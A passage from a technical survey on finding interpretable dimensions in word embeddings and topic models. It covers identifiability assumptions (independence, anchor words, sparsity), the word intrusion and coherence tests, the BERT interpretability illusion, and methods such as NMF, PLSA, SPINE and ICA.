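They then built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from simple children's stories and from Wikipedia. Most of the directions were not interpretable on their own. But each word has a positive or negative value on each direction, and words with the same pattern of signs on the strongest five to seven directions often belonged together. Five directions give 32 possible patterns. Some of the patterns grouped past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months or numbers. The evidence that the patterns are interpretable is mainly word clouds judged by eye.

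The sign patterns depend on the axes, since a rotation can change a word's signs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also grouped words by the distances between them in the space of the strongest directions. Rotations within that space do not change these distances. This method too produced groups of past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers, so the groups can be meaningful even if no individual axis is.

### Independent factors

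Choosing the correct rotation requires an assumption about how the data arose. One such assumption is that the underlying factors, called sources, are statistically independent, so that the amount of one gives no information about the amounts of the others. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence is enough to determine the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

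Gaussian sources are the exception because two independent ones with equal spread form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, no other independent sources form such a cloud. When other independent sources are mixed, the shape of the cloud therefore contains information about the original axes.

Rohe and Zeng used this fact to explain why varimax works. They measured how often a factor takes extreme values by its kurtosis, the average fourth power of its distance from the mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Take two independent factors with variance 1 and kurtosis *κ*. An axis at an angle *θ* to one of them has a kurtosis of

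$$3+(\kappa-3)(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

If *κ* is 10, the kurtosis is 10 along either factor and 6.5 halfway between them. Varimax favors rotations that give large fourth powers, so it finds the original factors. Rohe and Zeng proved that, with enough data, varimax recovers any fixed number of independent factors whose kurtosis is above 3, apart from order and sign. When they applied it to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, plots of the principal components showed Thurstone's streaks, and varimax lined them up with the axes.

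Han (2022) notes in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* that larger data sets often have more factors, and asks when varimax still works as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3. The question matters for language, which surely involves far more than the eight factors in the newspaper plots.

The theorem applies to language only if concepts occur independently of one another, and they do not. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, looked for independent components in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. For each word, they multiplied the squared values of two components, then averaged the products over all words. The average is 1 if the components are independent, but it was 2.32 for a component about DNA and one about acids. Components about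 cooked dishes and beer were also clearly dependent. The components were still easier to interpret than principal components, so the method can be useful even when its assumption is false. However, the theorem no longer guarantees that the components are the true sources.

### Anchor words

Another approach assumes that concepts only add to a text and never subtract from it. All entries in *W* and *C* must then be zero or positive, which excludes most rotations, though some freedom usually remains. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden showed in 2003 that this freedom disappears for images built from parts if each part has a pixel that no other part uses and the images show all combinations of the parts. The first condition is called separability. The corresponding assumption in topic models is that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs only in that topic.

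If the Bellcore collection were much larger and had exactly two topics, each word could be represented by a list of the share of its occurrences in each document. Every list would be a weighted average of two lists, one for each topic, so all the words would lie on a line between the two topics. If "user" occurs only in human-computer interaction and "graph" only in graph theory, they lie at the two ends, with "survey" somewhere between them, so the ends of the line represent the two topics. Topics slightly further apart might also fit, but "user" and "graph" would then both be mixtures, which the anchor assumption rules out.

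This assumption is weaker than the ones in Papadimitriou and colleagues' theorem about LSA, which assumes that every topic has its own set of words and every document has a single topic. For language, the weaker assumption would require each concept to have at least one word that people use only when that concept is present. A technical subject may well have such a word, though even "graph" also means a chart. It is harder to think of one for size, cause or the past tense.

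### Few concepts at a time

Sparsity, the assumption behind Thurstone's simple structure, means that each text involves only a few of the possible concepts. If there were two concepts and every text involved just one, the texts would lie along two lines through the origin. Each text would have one nonzero coordinate if the axes followed those lines, but two if the axes were turned by 45 degrees.

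If each text combines two of three concepts, the texts lie in three planes, and each concept's direction is the line where two of those planes meet. Finding that line requires texts that pair the concept with each of the other two. If the concept appeared with only one of them, the texts would not determine its direction within the plane the two share. The theorem of Peng and colleagues requires varied combinations for a similar reason.

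Sparsity can also support varimax. Rohe and Zeng proved that any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3. For example, a factor that is zero in nine texts out of ten, and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 10. But varimax still requires the factors to be independent.

Language seems to meet part of this assumption, since a headline about tennis involves few of the concepts people know. But tense is present in almost every English sentence, and some concepts rarely appear without a specific other concept. A text about Wimbledon nearly always involves tennis. The shortest descriptions may also use units people would want to divide further, such as "blue square" in the example from Leask and colleagues.

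## Testing whether a dimension means something

Assumptions such as independence or sparsity can single out one set of axes, but they don't guarantee that people can interpret those axes. The usual check is to list the words with the highest values on an axis and look for a common theme. If the list begins with "graph", "trees" and "minors", the axis seems to represent graph theory.

A researcher who gives the axis that label may be claiming any of three things:

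- People can label the dimension, because its top words visibly belong together.
- The label predicts new cases. "Vertex" should also have a high value, and "oak" a low one.
- The model uses the dimension as the label says. If a language model contains it, raising its value should make the model write more about graph theory.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A label may fit the ten words that score highest on a dimension but no others. A label may also predict a dimension's values perfectly even though the rest of the network doesn't use that dimension.

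### The word intrusion test

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of whether people can see what a dimension's top words have in common. Judges see six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the dimension's top words. The sixth, the intruder, has a low value on this dimension but a high value on another, so that judges can't spot it just because it is rare. Given "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people quickly choose "apple". Given "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

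Chang and colleagues applied the test to topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. They compared probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers judged each item, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder.

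A topic with the top words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored high. Another had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. Topics whose words had many dictionary senses tended to score lower.

LDA usually scored best, at roughly 0.8, and the correlated topic model generally scored worst. Yet in five of six comparisons, the correlated topic model was the best at predicting the words of documents it had not been trained on, giving the highest average rank to the words that occurred. Models that predicted better tended to get lower scores from people. Chang and colleagues suggested that models with many narrow topics gain accuracy but become less readable.

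The evidence for this trade-off has some weaknesses. On a second measure of prediction, the probability assigned to the held-back words, the correlated topic model came first in only three of the six comparisons. Its topics are related to one another, so some intruders may have been harder to spot because they came from a topic close to the one under test. But the correlated topic model also did worst on a separate test, in which people saw the start of a document and four topics and had to pick the topic that the model had not assigned to the document.

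Newer methods can also produce units that are hard to interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found this in sparse autoencoders for images, even though they reconstructed their input accurately.

### Automatic coherence scores

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula to replace them. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found several that agreed with people fairly well. The most popular became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a rescaled version of the quantity that word2vec approximates:

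$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability that a short stretch of text, often ten words, contains the word *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that it contains both words. The result is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each word occurs in one stretch in a hundred, and both occur in one in a thousand, the result is 1/3. A topic's coherence is the average result over all pairs of its top words.

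In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers that claimed better coherence for topic models based on neural networks, and found that none had checked the claim with human judges. They then compared LDA with two neural models on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. They calculated that they needed at least 15 judges per topic to detect differences reliably, so Chang's eight were too few.

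One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automatic measure. People found the intruders in its topics more often than in LDA's, but rated LDA's topics higher. The correlations between automatic and human scores for individual topics were only 0.17 to 0.48. In simulated comparisons between sets of topics, about a fifth of the differences found using even the best automatic score did not appear in the human judgments.

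Some topics show why NPMI and human judgments differ. A topic with "inc", "6mo", "earns", "otc" and "rev" had a high NPMI of 0.56 because these financial abbreviations often occur together in the newspaper, but people rated it 1.6 out of 3 on average. A topic with "city", "mayor", "state" and "officials" had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every judge found its intruder.

People can also miss a real theme. Only 23% found the intruder in a property-listing topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "market". A meaningful dimension may therefore score low because the judges don't know the documents.

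Coherence scores and intrusion tests can disagree even when the judges know the subject. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as judges. The model with the highest coherence had the lowest intrusion score, 69%, and the model with the second-lowest coherence had the highest, 90%. Intruders that were closer in meaning to the topic's words were slightly harder to find, but correcting for this did not change the ranking.

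### Baselines and automatic labels

An intrusion score means little without a baseline. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, used items with five words, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They tested both ends of 512 dimensions, first using word2vec's own axes and then using principal and independent components of the same vectors. Three people and two language models took the test:

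| Judge | word2vec axes | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

A score of 42% is better than it looks because most independent components seem to have a theme at only one end. Perfect scores at that end and guesses at the other would average 60%. For word2vec's own axes, all three judges chose the true intruder in 90 items but the same wrong word in 120, so agreement among judges is not enough to show that they have found what a dimension represents.

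GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček gave it each item five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and required at least three correct answers to pass. Random guessing would pass only about 6% of items under this rule, so the human and machine scores are not strictly comparable. Both humans and GPT-3.5 still scored higher on the independent components.

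A program can also choose labels from a database. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues used ConceptNet, which records everyday facts, such as lemons being sour. They converted word vectors into sparse ones with 1,000 dimensions and labeled each dimension with the concept that ConceptNet linked most strongly, relative to chance, to the words with nonzero values on it. The dimension with "maize", "crops" and "wheat" got the label "farm". One with "porgy", "tchaikovsky", "bluebeard" and "falstaff" got "Greek mythology", although its words have more to do with opera.

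Balogh and colleagues labeled dimensions with concepts using 60% of each concept's words and tested the labels on the rest. In one version, an average of half of a concept's remaining words had nonzero values on at least one dimension labeled with that concept. About 5% of words would have nonzero values on a dimension chosen at random, though the chance of a match is higher for a concept that labels several dimensions. Precision was much lower, partly because ConceptNet lacks links such as one between "tesla" and cars.

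Another test compared each dimension's ten top words with ten random words that had a value of zero on that dimension. The top words were closer together in ConceptNet for 66 to 73% of dimensions, depending on how the sparse vectors were made. The top words of one exception included "contiguity", "plume", "maghreb", "tchaikovsky" and "acuminate".

### An interpretability illusion

Comparing a dimension with random words or sentences is not always enough to show what it means, because its apparent meaning can change with the collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, calling each a neuron. They looked for the ten sentences that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In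 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets had the highest values on a neuron, some lay furthest along a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators did not know which kind they were reading. Two annotators judged each set, and these are the shares in which both found a pattern:

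| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random draws | 14% |

The neurons look highly meaningful against a baseline of random sentences, but no more meaningful than random directions. On average, a neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the arrangement of the vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours with a common theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the theme changes with the dataset. The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one reported almost three times as many per set as another.

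They did find some directions with a more consistent meaning. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by their value on a neuron, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words occurred in each group. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. Words like "can", "is" and "that" showed steady trends most often, and a person looking for a topic in ten sentences would probably overlook them.

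A label therefore needs testing on several datasets and against random directions. Networks with random weights are a similar control for sparse autoencoders.

### Labels chosen after the fact

Someone who chooses a label after reading the top examples will naturally choose one that fits them. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to label topics and explain their reasoning. Participants tended to start from a few striking words, then adjust their interpretation to fit the others. What they noticed depended on what they knew. In one of the paper's examples, a topic with "logic", "quantum", "formal" and "automata" could suggest the study of meaning to a linguist and quantum physics to someone else.

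The intrusion test can't show which label is right for a topic. In a study of opinions on immigration, two topics shared five of their ten top words. The researchers labelled one as deportation after a short time in jail and the other as deportation without prison. As Hingmire and colleagues point out, people could find the intruder in both topics even if neither label were right.

A better test is to apply the label to examples that weren't used to choose it. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), a person reads 15 top words and seven documents from a topic, writes a label, and then rates how well seven other documents fit the label, from 1 to 5. If the label captures the topic, the ratings should rise with the weight the model assigns to the topic in each document. On Wikipedia articles, the ratings generally rose with the weight, most clearly for LDA, but they tended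 to fall for several topics from BERTopic, a newer method.

The new examples should also include weaker cases, because a label may describe only the strongest ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intrusion test to 56 units from sparse autoencoders. Judges saw four passages that activated a unit to a similar degree and one that did not activate it. They identified the odd passage 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest, compared with 20% for guessing.

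### Language models as judges

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves and compared their answers with those of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's scores for the units correlated with the human scores at 0.85, similar to the 0.87 between two people on a smaller set. The model generally gave units lower interpretability scores than people did, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too subtle for people to notice. Scores from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, correlated less well with human scores, at 0.64.

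Results on topics are more mixed. In *ProxAnn*, the best language models could replace a randomly chosen person when rating single documents. Ranking whole topics by quality was harder. The larger models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at about 0.2 to 0.5, but a single person's ranking correlated no better with the other people's, at about 0.1 to 0.4. NPMI's correlation was around zero or slightly below. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), models judged whether themes matched a set of texts. The best model's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

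How well two coherence measures agree can also depend on the texts. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared NPMI with a language model's coherence ratings on three collections. The correlation was 0.55 on one and −0.34 on another. Without human ratings of the same topics, one can't tell which score was wrong.

### Changing the dimension

Even a label that predicts new cases well may not describe what the dimension does in the model. Suppose a dimension in a language model has a high value whenever the text is in French. The label "French" predicts that value, but the language the model writes in may depend on other dimensions. A researcher can test this by raising the value or setting it to zero while the model runs, and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. Paulo and Belrose warn that most methods of scoring labels measure only correlation and can miss such effects.

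A stricter test replaces the real activations of a sparse autoencoder's units with values that a language model predicts from their labels. If the labels captured everything important, the network would still work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and got mostly negative results. The labels, or the predictions made from them, therefore left out information the network needed.

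## Methods that pick out readable dimensions

Researchers can compute dimensions and then test them, or they can choose a method that makes readable dimensions more likely, for example by forbidding negative numbers, giving each word only a few nonzero numbers, or making the dimensions as independent as possible. They developed most of these methods between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, for tables of word counts and for vectors like those of word2vec. Language models have since replaced such vectors for most purposes, and sparse autoencoders now apply some of the same ideas to the models' activations.

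### Parts that only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table by the product of two smaller ones, as LSA does, but neither may contain a negative number. For *k* parts, it looks for word weights *w* and title weights *h* that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(x_{ij}-\sum_{l=1}^{k}w_{il}h_{lj}\Big)^2,\qquad w_{il}\ge 0,\quad h_{lj}\ge 0$$

One way to find *w* and *h* is to start with random positive numbers, choose the best *w* for the current *h*, then the best *h* for the new *w*, and repeat until the error stops falling.

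Splitting the Bellcore table into two parts gives one part for each topic. When the word weights in each part are scaled to add up to 1, the first part has "system" at 0.24, "user" at 0.15 and "EPS" at 0.11, with smaller weights for the other words on human-computer interaction. The second has "graph" at 0.35, "trees" at 0.28, "minors" at 0.25 and "survey" at 0.12. "Survey" also has a weight of 0.07 in the first part. In LSA, this overlap forced negative loadings on other words along the graph theory axis, but here "system" has a weight of zero in the graph theory part. The estimate for "human" in title m3, which was −0.16 occurrences in LSA, is also zero.

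Parts that can only be added together are easier to interpret because they can't cancel each other out. If negative numbers are allowed, one part can contain words that another part removes, so a reader has to know all the parts to work out what any of them contributes. For photographs of faces, the principal components look like distorted whole faces, while non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) produces mouths, noses and other pieces of a face.

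NMF can also separate the senses of a word. In a factorisation of 30,991 encyclopedia articles into 200 parts, "lead" has a high weight in two parts, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". The article on the United States Constitution is mainly the sum of a part about courts and a part about presidents and Congress.

However, the procedure can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Different random starts may therefore produce different parts.

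### Topics as probabilities

Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which Chang and colleagues tested under the name pLSI, dates from 1999. It is close to NMF, but its weights are probabilities. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is

$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_z P(w\mid z)\,P(z\mid d)$$

where *z* stands for a topic. The aim is to find the probabilities that make the observed word counts most likely.

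The calculation alternates between two steps. The first estimates which topic each word of each document came from. Suppose that title c2 is currently 90% human-computer interaction and 10% graph theory, and that "survey" has a probability of 0.07 in the first topic and 0.12 in the second. The products are 0.063 and 0.012, so there is an 84% probability that "survey" in c2 came from human-computer interaction. The second step uses these estimates to recalculate the topics' word probabilities and each document's mixture of topics.

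*Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (Hofmann, 2013) fitted a model with 128 topics to 1,568 abstracts on clustering. "Segment" was prominent in two topics, one with "texture", "tissue" and "brain", and another with "speaker", "speech" and "signal". The model assigned "segment" to the image topic with 95% probability in an abstract about medical images, and to the speech topic with 87% probability in one about speech. LSA gives each word a single vector, so it cannot make this distinction. But Hofmann picked the examples to illustrate ambiguous words, so they don't show how readable the other topics were.

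PLSA also improved search. On the 1,033 medical abstracts used earlier to test LSA, Hofmann measured an average precision of 63.9% for PLSA, 51.7% for LSA and 44.3% for word matching. On the information science abstracts, where LSA had hardly helped, PLSA reached 18.8%, compared with about 13% for the other two methods.

PLSA estimates a separate mixture of topics for every document, so the number of parameters grows with the collection and the model can fit noise in the data. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) instead treats all the mixtures as draws from one probability distribution. To generate a document, LDA draws a mixture from this distribution. For each word, it then draws a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic.

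LDA's topics did well in Chang and colleagues' intrusion test, but they can depend on how the model is fitted as well as on the texts. Programs can't calculate the best fit exactly for a realistic collection, so they approximate it. Lafferty (2013), in *Expectation-Propogation for the Generative Aspect Model*, found that a common approximation can give inaccurate results and bias the topics, and that another stays closer to the model.

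### Sparse word vectors

Most numbers in a word2vec vector are nonzero, and many are negative. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues applied a sparse form of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to a table of how often words occur together. Each word's vector then had only a few positive numbers, and the rest were zero.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead. They rewrote each vector *x* as a combination of directions from a dictionary *D*, with weights *a*, by minimising

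$$\sum_i\Big(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_l|a_{il}|\Big)+\tau\lVert D\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error. The second penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes small weights to exactly zero unless they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. The last term keeps the dictionary's directions short, because longer directions would make it possible to avoid the penalty by shrinking all the weights.

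This penalty depends on the axes, unlike an error measured by distance alone. In the earlier example, the vector for "surfing" is (0.6, 0.8) on the axes "sea" and "sport", and its absolute values add up to 1.4. On the turned axes, the vector is (0.99, 0.14) and the sum is 1.13. The sum also falls for "sailing", so the penalty is lower with the axis "water sports".

One of the sets of vectors that Faruqui and colleagues converted came from GloVe, which learns word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. They turned its 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 91% were zero, so an average word still had about 270 nonzero numbers, nearly as many as before.

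In another set of vectors, the top words of one original dimension were "combat", "guard", "honor", "bow", "trim" and "naval". The top words of one dimension in the sparse version were "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief". Across four sets of vectors, three judges found the intruder among five words 71% of the time for the sparse dimensions and 57% of the time for the original ones.

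Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used a small neural network to make vectors sparse. The network takes in a word's 300 numbers with some random noise added, converts them into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and tries to rebuild the original vector from those values. Training minimises the error in rebuilding plus two penalties. One applies to any unit whose average value over all words exceeds 0.15. The other adds

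$$z(1-z)$$

for each value *z*. This is zero when *z* is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5, so it pushes units to be clearly on or off.

For "remote", SPINE found one dimension with "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", and another with "button", "click" and "keyboard". Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 dimensions of each kind on paid online workers, who would find the intruder 20% of the time by guessing:

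| Starting vectors | Original dimensions | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The dense dimensions score little better than chance. Faruqui and colleagues' method does much worse here than in their own test, probably in part because they tested only the 25 dimensions of each set on which words varied most, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random. SPINE also had an advantage because its settings came from a search for high scores on an automatic coherence measure, while the other method's settings were chosen to suit a word similarity task.

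Later methods took their dimensions from other sources. *Word Equations* (2020) labels each dimension with a word, such as "ant". Judges found significantly more intruders when they could see the label, though the label also showed them which theme to look for. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compared a newer method with SPINE on French words. One SPINE item contained "suffrage", "urne" (ballot box), "législative" (legislative) and the intruder "colmatage" (sealing). Judges found the intruders about equally often for both methods, but the newer one used 4,708 dimensions and SPINE only 1,000.

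### What readability costs

Sparse vectors often gave more accurate results than the originals. Faruqui and colleagues used them in seven language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. Some of the gain may come from the sparse vectors being longer, which gives a classifier more numbers to work with. For GloVe, the average score rose as the sparse vectors got longer, up to ten times the original length.

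SPINE vectors do worse than the originals mainly on tests of word similarity. Subramanian and colleagues found that the correlation between cosines and human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. On six classification tasks, the SPINE vectors made from GloVe did better than GloVe on all six, while those made from word2vec did better than word2vec on three and worse on three.

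A stronger preference for readable dimensions lowers performance further. With 2,000 or more units, SPINE's dimensions became easier to read, but its vectors did much worse on the tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, every word could have its own dimension. Each dimension would then be perfectly clear, but the vectors would no longer show that any two words are related.

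### Atoms of discourse

An ambiguous word's single vector is an average of its senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this average can be taken apart again. For "tie", they proposed that

$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3v_{\text{tie3}}+\dots$$

where the vectors on the right are the ones that the clothing sense, the drawn match and so on would have if each were a separate word. Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

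The argument starts from a model of how texts arise. At each point in a text there is a "discourse", a vector *c* that represents what the text is about, and the probability of each word *w* is proportional to

$$e^{c\cdot v_w}$$

Arora and colleagues derived from this that one can approximate a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The average over all the contexts of "tie" is a weighted average of the averages for its separate senses. A linear transformation preserves weighted averages, so the vector for "tie" must also be approximately a weighted average of the vectors for its senses.

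They tested the derivation by fitting the transformation to two thirds of the words and predicting the vectors of the rest. The predicted and real vectors had an average cosine of about 0.95. They also created artificial ambiguous words by merging random pairs, as if every "banana" and every "door" in Wikipedia became "bananadoor". With ten merged pairs, the merged words' vectors had a cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted averages. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7.

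Since one can write a vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, Arora and colleagues looked for a dictionary that works for all words together, and allowed each word at most five directions. They called the directions "atoms of discourse" and used about 2,000 of them for vectors with 300 dimensions. The words nearest to one atom are "orchestra", "philharmonic", "conductor" and "symphony". For "tie", the five atoms had these nearest words:

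- "trousers", "blouse", "waistcoat"
- "season", "teams", "winning"
- "scoreline", "goalless", "equaliser"
- "wires", "cables", "wiring"
- "operatic", "soprano", "mezzo"

The last atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two are often wrong. A word with only two senses still gets up to five atoms. Most of the weights were positive even though the method allowed negative ones, which supports the idea that concepts combine by addition.

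The number of atoms had some empirical basis. When Arora and colleagues repeated the calculation from different random starts, most atoms in one result had a very close match in the other, and merging the two sets left about 2,000. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

To check the senses, they devised a "police lineup" for 200 ambiguous words. For each word, a program is given 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and must pick the word's real senses. The words describing one sense of "bat" include "nocturnal", "wing", "cave" and "fly". When the program picked four senses per word, 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the real senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. Vectors made by Murphy and colleagues' method scored 25 to 28 percentage points lower.

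The atoms are still too coarse to be a list of word senses. WordNet contains far more than 2,000 senses, so the program had to use the word's own vector as well as its atoms.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose values across words are as independent of each other as possible. It first shifts the vectors so that their average is zero, then stretches or shrinks the space so that they vary equally in every direction. The only remaining choice is how to rotate the axes. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so ICA picks the rotation that makes the values on each axis as far from a bell curve as possible.

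Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. One axis had "cars", "car" and "ferrari" among its top words, and another was about Italy. "Ferrari" had high values on both, so they described it as the sum of a car axis and an Italian axis. The vector for "Kurosawa", the film director, combined a film axis and a Japanese axis.

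They also scored the axes automatically by comparing how far each axis's top words were from an intruder word with how far they were from one another. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and principal components 1.13, where 1 would mean that the intruder was no further away than the other words. ICA vectors also retained more of their accuracy than the alternatives when all but each word's largest values were set to zero.

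Musil and Mareček combined components by multiplying their values. In vectors trained on fiction, one component was about sounds and another about animals, and the words with the highest products of the two included "growl", "barking", "purr" and "chirping". Multiplying the sound component by one about doors gave "click", "creak" and "thud". These combinations are good evidence that the components have meanings people can use, though the published examples for most pairs were hand-picked.

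### Which components come back

ICA programs start from random values, so a component may appear in one run and not in the next. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times for each of three languages. They used 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec, for 50,000 words per language. They then grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by similarity. A cluster's score was the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components, so a score near 1 meant that nearly the same component recurred across runs.

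Only 118 of the 300 clusters scored above 0.8 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese, so between a fifth and two fifths of the components were reliably reproducible. Musil and Mareček had compared two runs on English vectors and found that a large proportion of components had exactly one strong match, but did not count them.

Yamagiwa and colleagues suggested that ICA axes are nearly universal across languages. They ran ICA separately on seven languages, paired the axes using translated words, and found similar patterns for first names, ships, countries, plants and meals. They then tested whether the matched axes could translate English words into five other European languages. The right translation was the nearest word 19% of the time with ICA and 1% with principal components. A linear map fitted to known translations reached 85%. The axes therefore share only some of their content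 across languages.

Li and colleagues used a stricter statistical test on the 118 most stable components from each language, including some Japanese and Chinese ones that scored below 0.8. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three languages. One group had "boat", "sail" and "buoy" in English, and words for fishermen and whaling in Japanese and Chinese. Others were about war, film, religion and mathematics. Of the 118 English components, 37 matched a component in at least one of the other languages.

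Five people who knew all three languages judged whether matched components were similar enough. Their agreement with one another was only fair (kappa of 0.36), and kappa doesn't measure how many matches they accepted.

### What remains dependent

Oyama and colleagues, who measured the dependence between components, also looked for the words that contributed most to the strongest dependences. A component about Greece and one about goddesses were linked by words such as "Demeter", "Hera" and "Aphrodite", which have high values on both. They then asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether a component was closer in meaning to the component most dependent on it or to a nearly independent one. It chose the most dependent component in 69% of comparisons and the nearly independent one in 27%.

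These links show that some components represent related concepts. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) arranged 300 components in a sequence by the similarity of their top words. One stretch ran from Russia through Poland, Germany, France and Canada to Australia. When neighbouring axes were merged to shorten the vectors, the results on word tasks were usually at least as good as those from principal components or ordinary ICA. Some components can therefore be combined into broader ones without much loss, and ICA does not determine the right level of detail.

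### What the analyst still chooses

Each method removes some of the freedom to choose axes, but leaves other choices open:

| Method | Choices | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| PLSA | number of topics | 128 for the clustering abstracts |
| Faruqui and colleagues | vector length, penalty *λ* | 3,000 and 1.0 for GloVe |
| SPINE | number of units, highest average value without a penalty | 1,000 and 0.15 |
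| Atoms of discourse | number of atoms, atoms per word | about 2,000 and 5 |
| ICA | number of components | 300 for vectors with 300 dimensions |

Most of these values came from trying several and keeping the ones that did best on a task or a coherence score. ICA cannot find more components than the vectors have dimensions. It returns as many components as the analyst requests, so if the data contain fewer independent sources, the extra components are only noise. In 512-dimensional vectors, Musil and Mareček counted about 360 components on which the words with the strongest values lay mostly at one end, and they suspected that the rest were mainly noise.

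Preparing the data can matter as much as the method. Before looking for components, ICA rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, which gives minor differences between words the same weight as major ones. SPINE's dimensions also depended on the vectors it started from. One of the strongest dimensions for "internet" had "youtube", "myspace" and "advertising" as its top words when SPINE started from GloVe vectors, and "hacker", "spam" and "cyber" when it started from word2vec.

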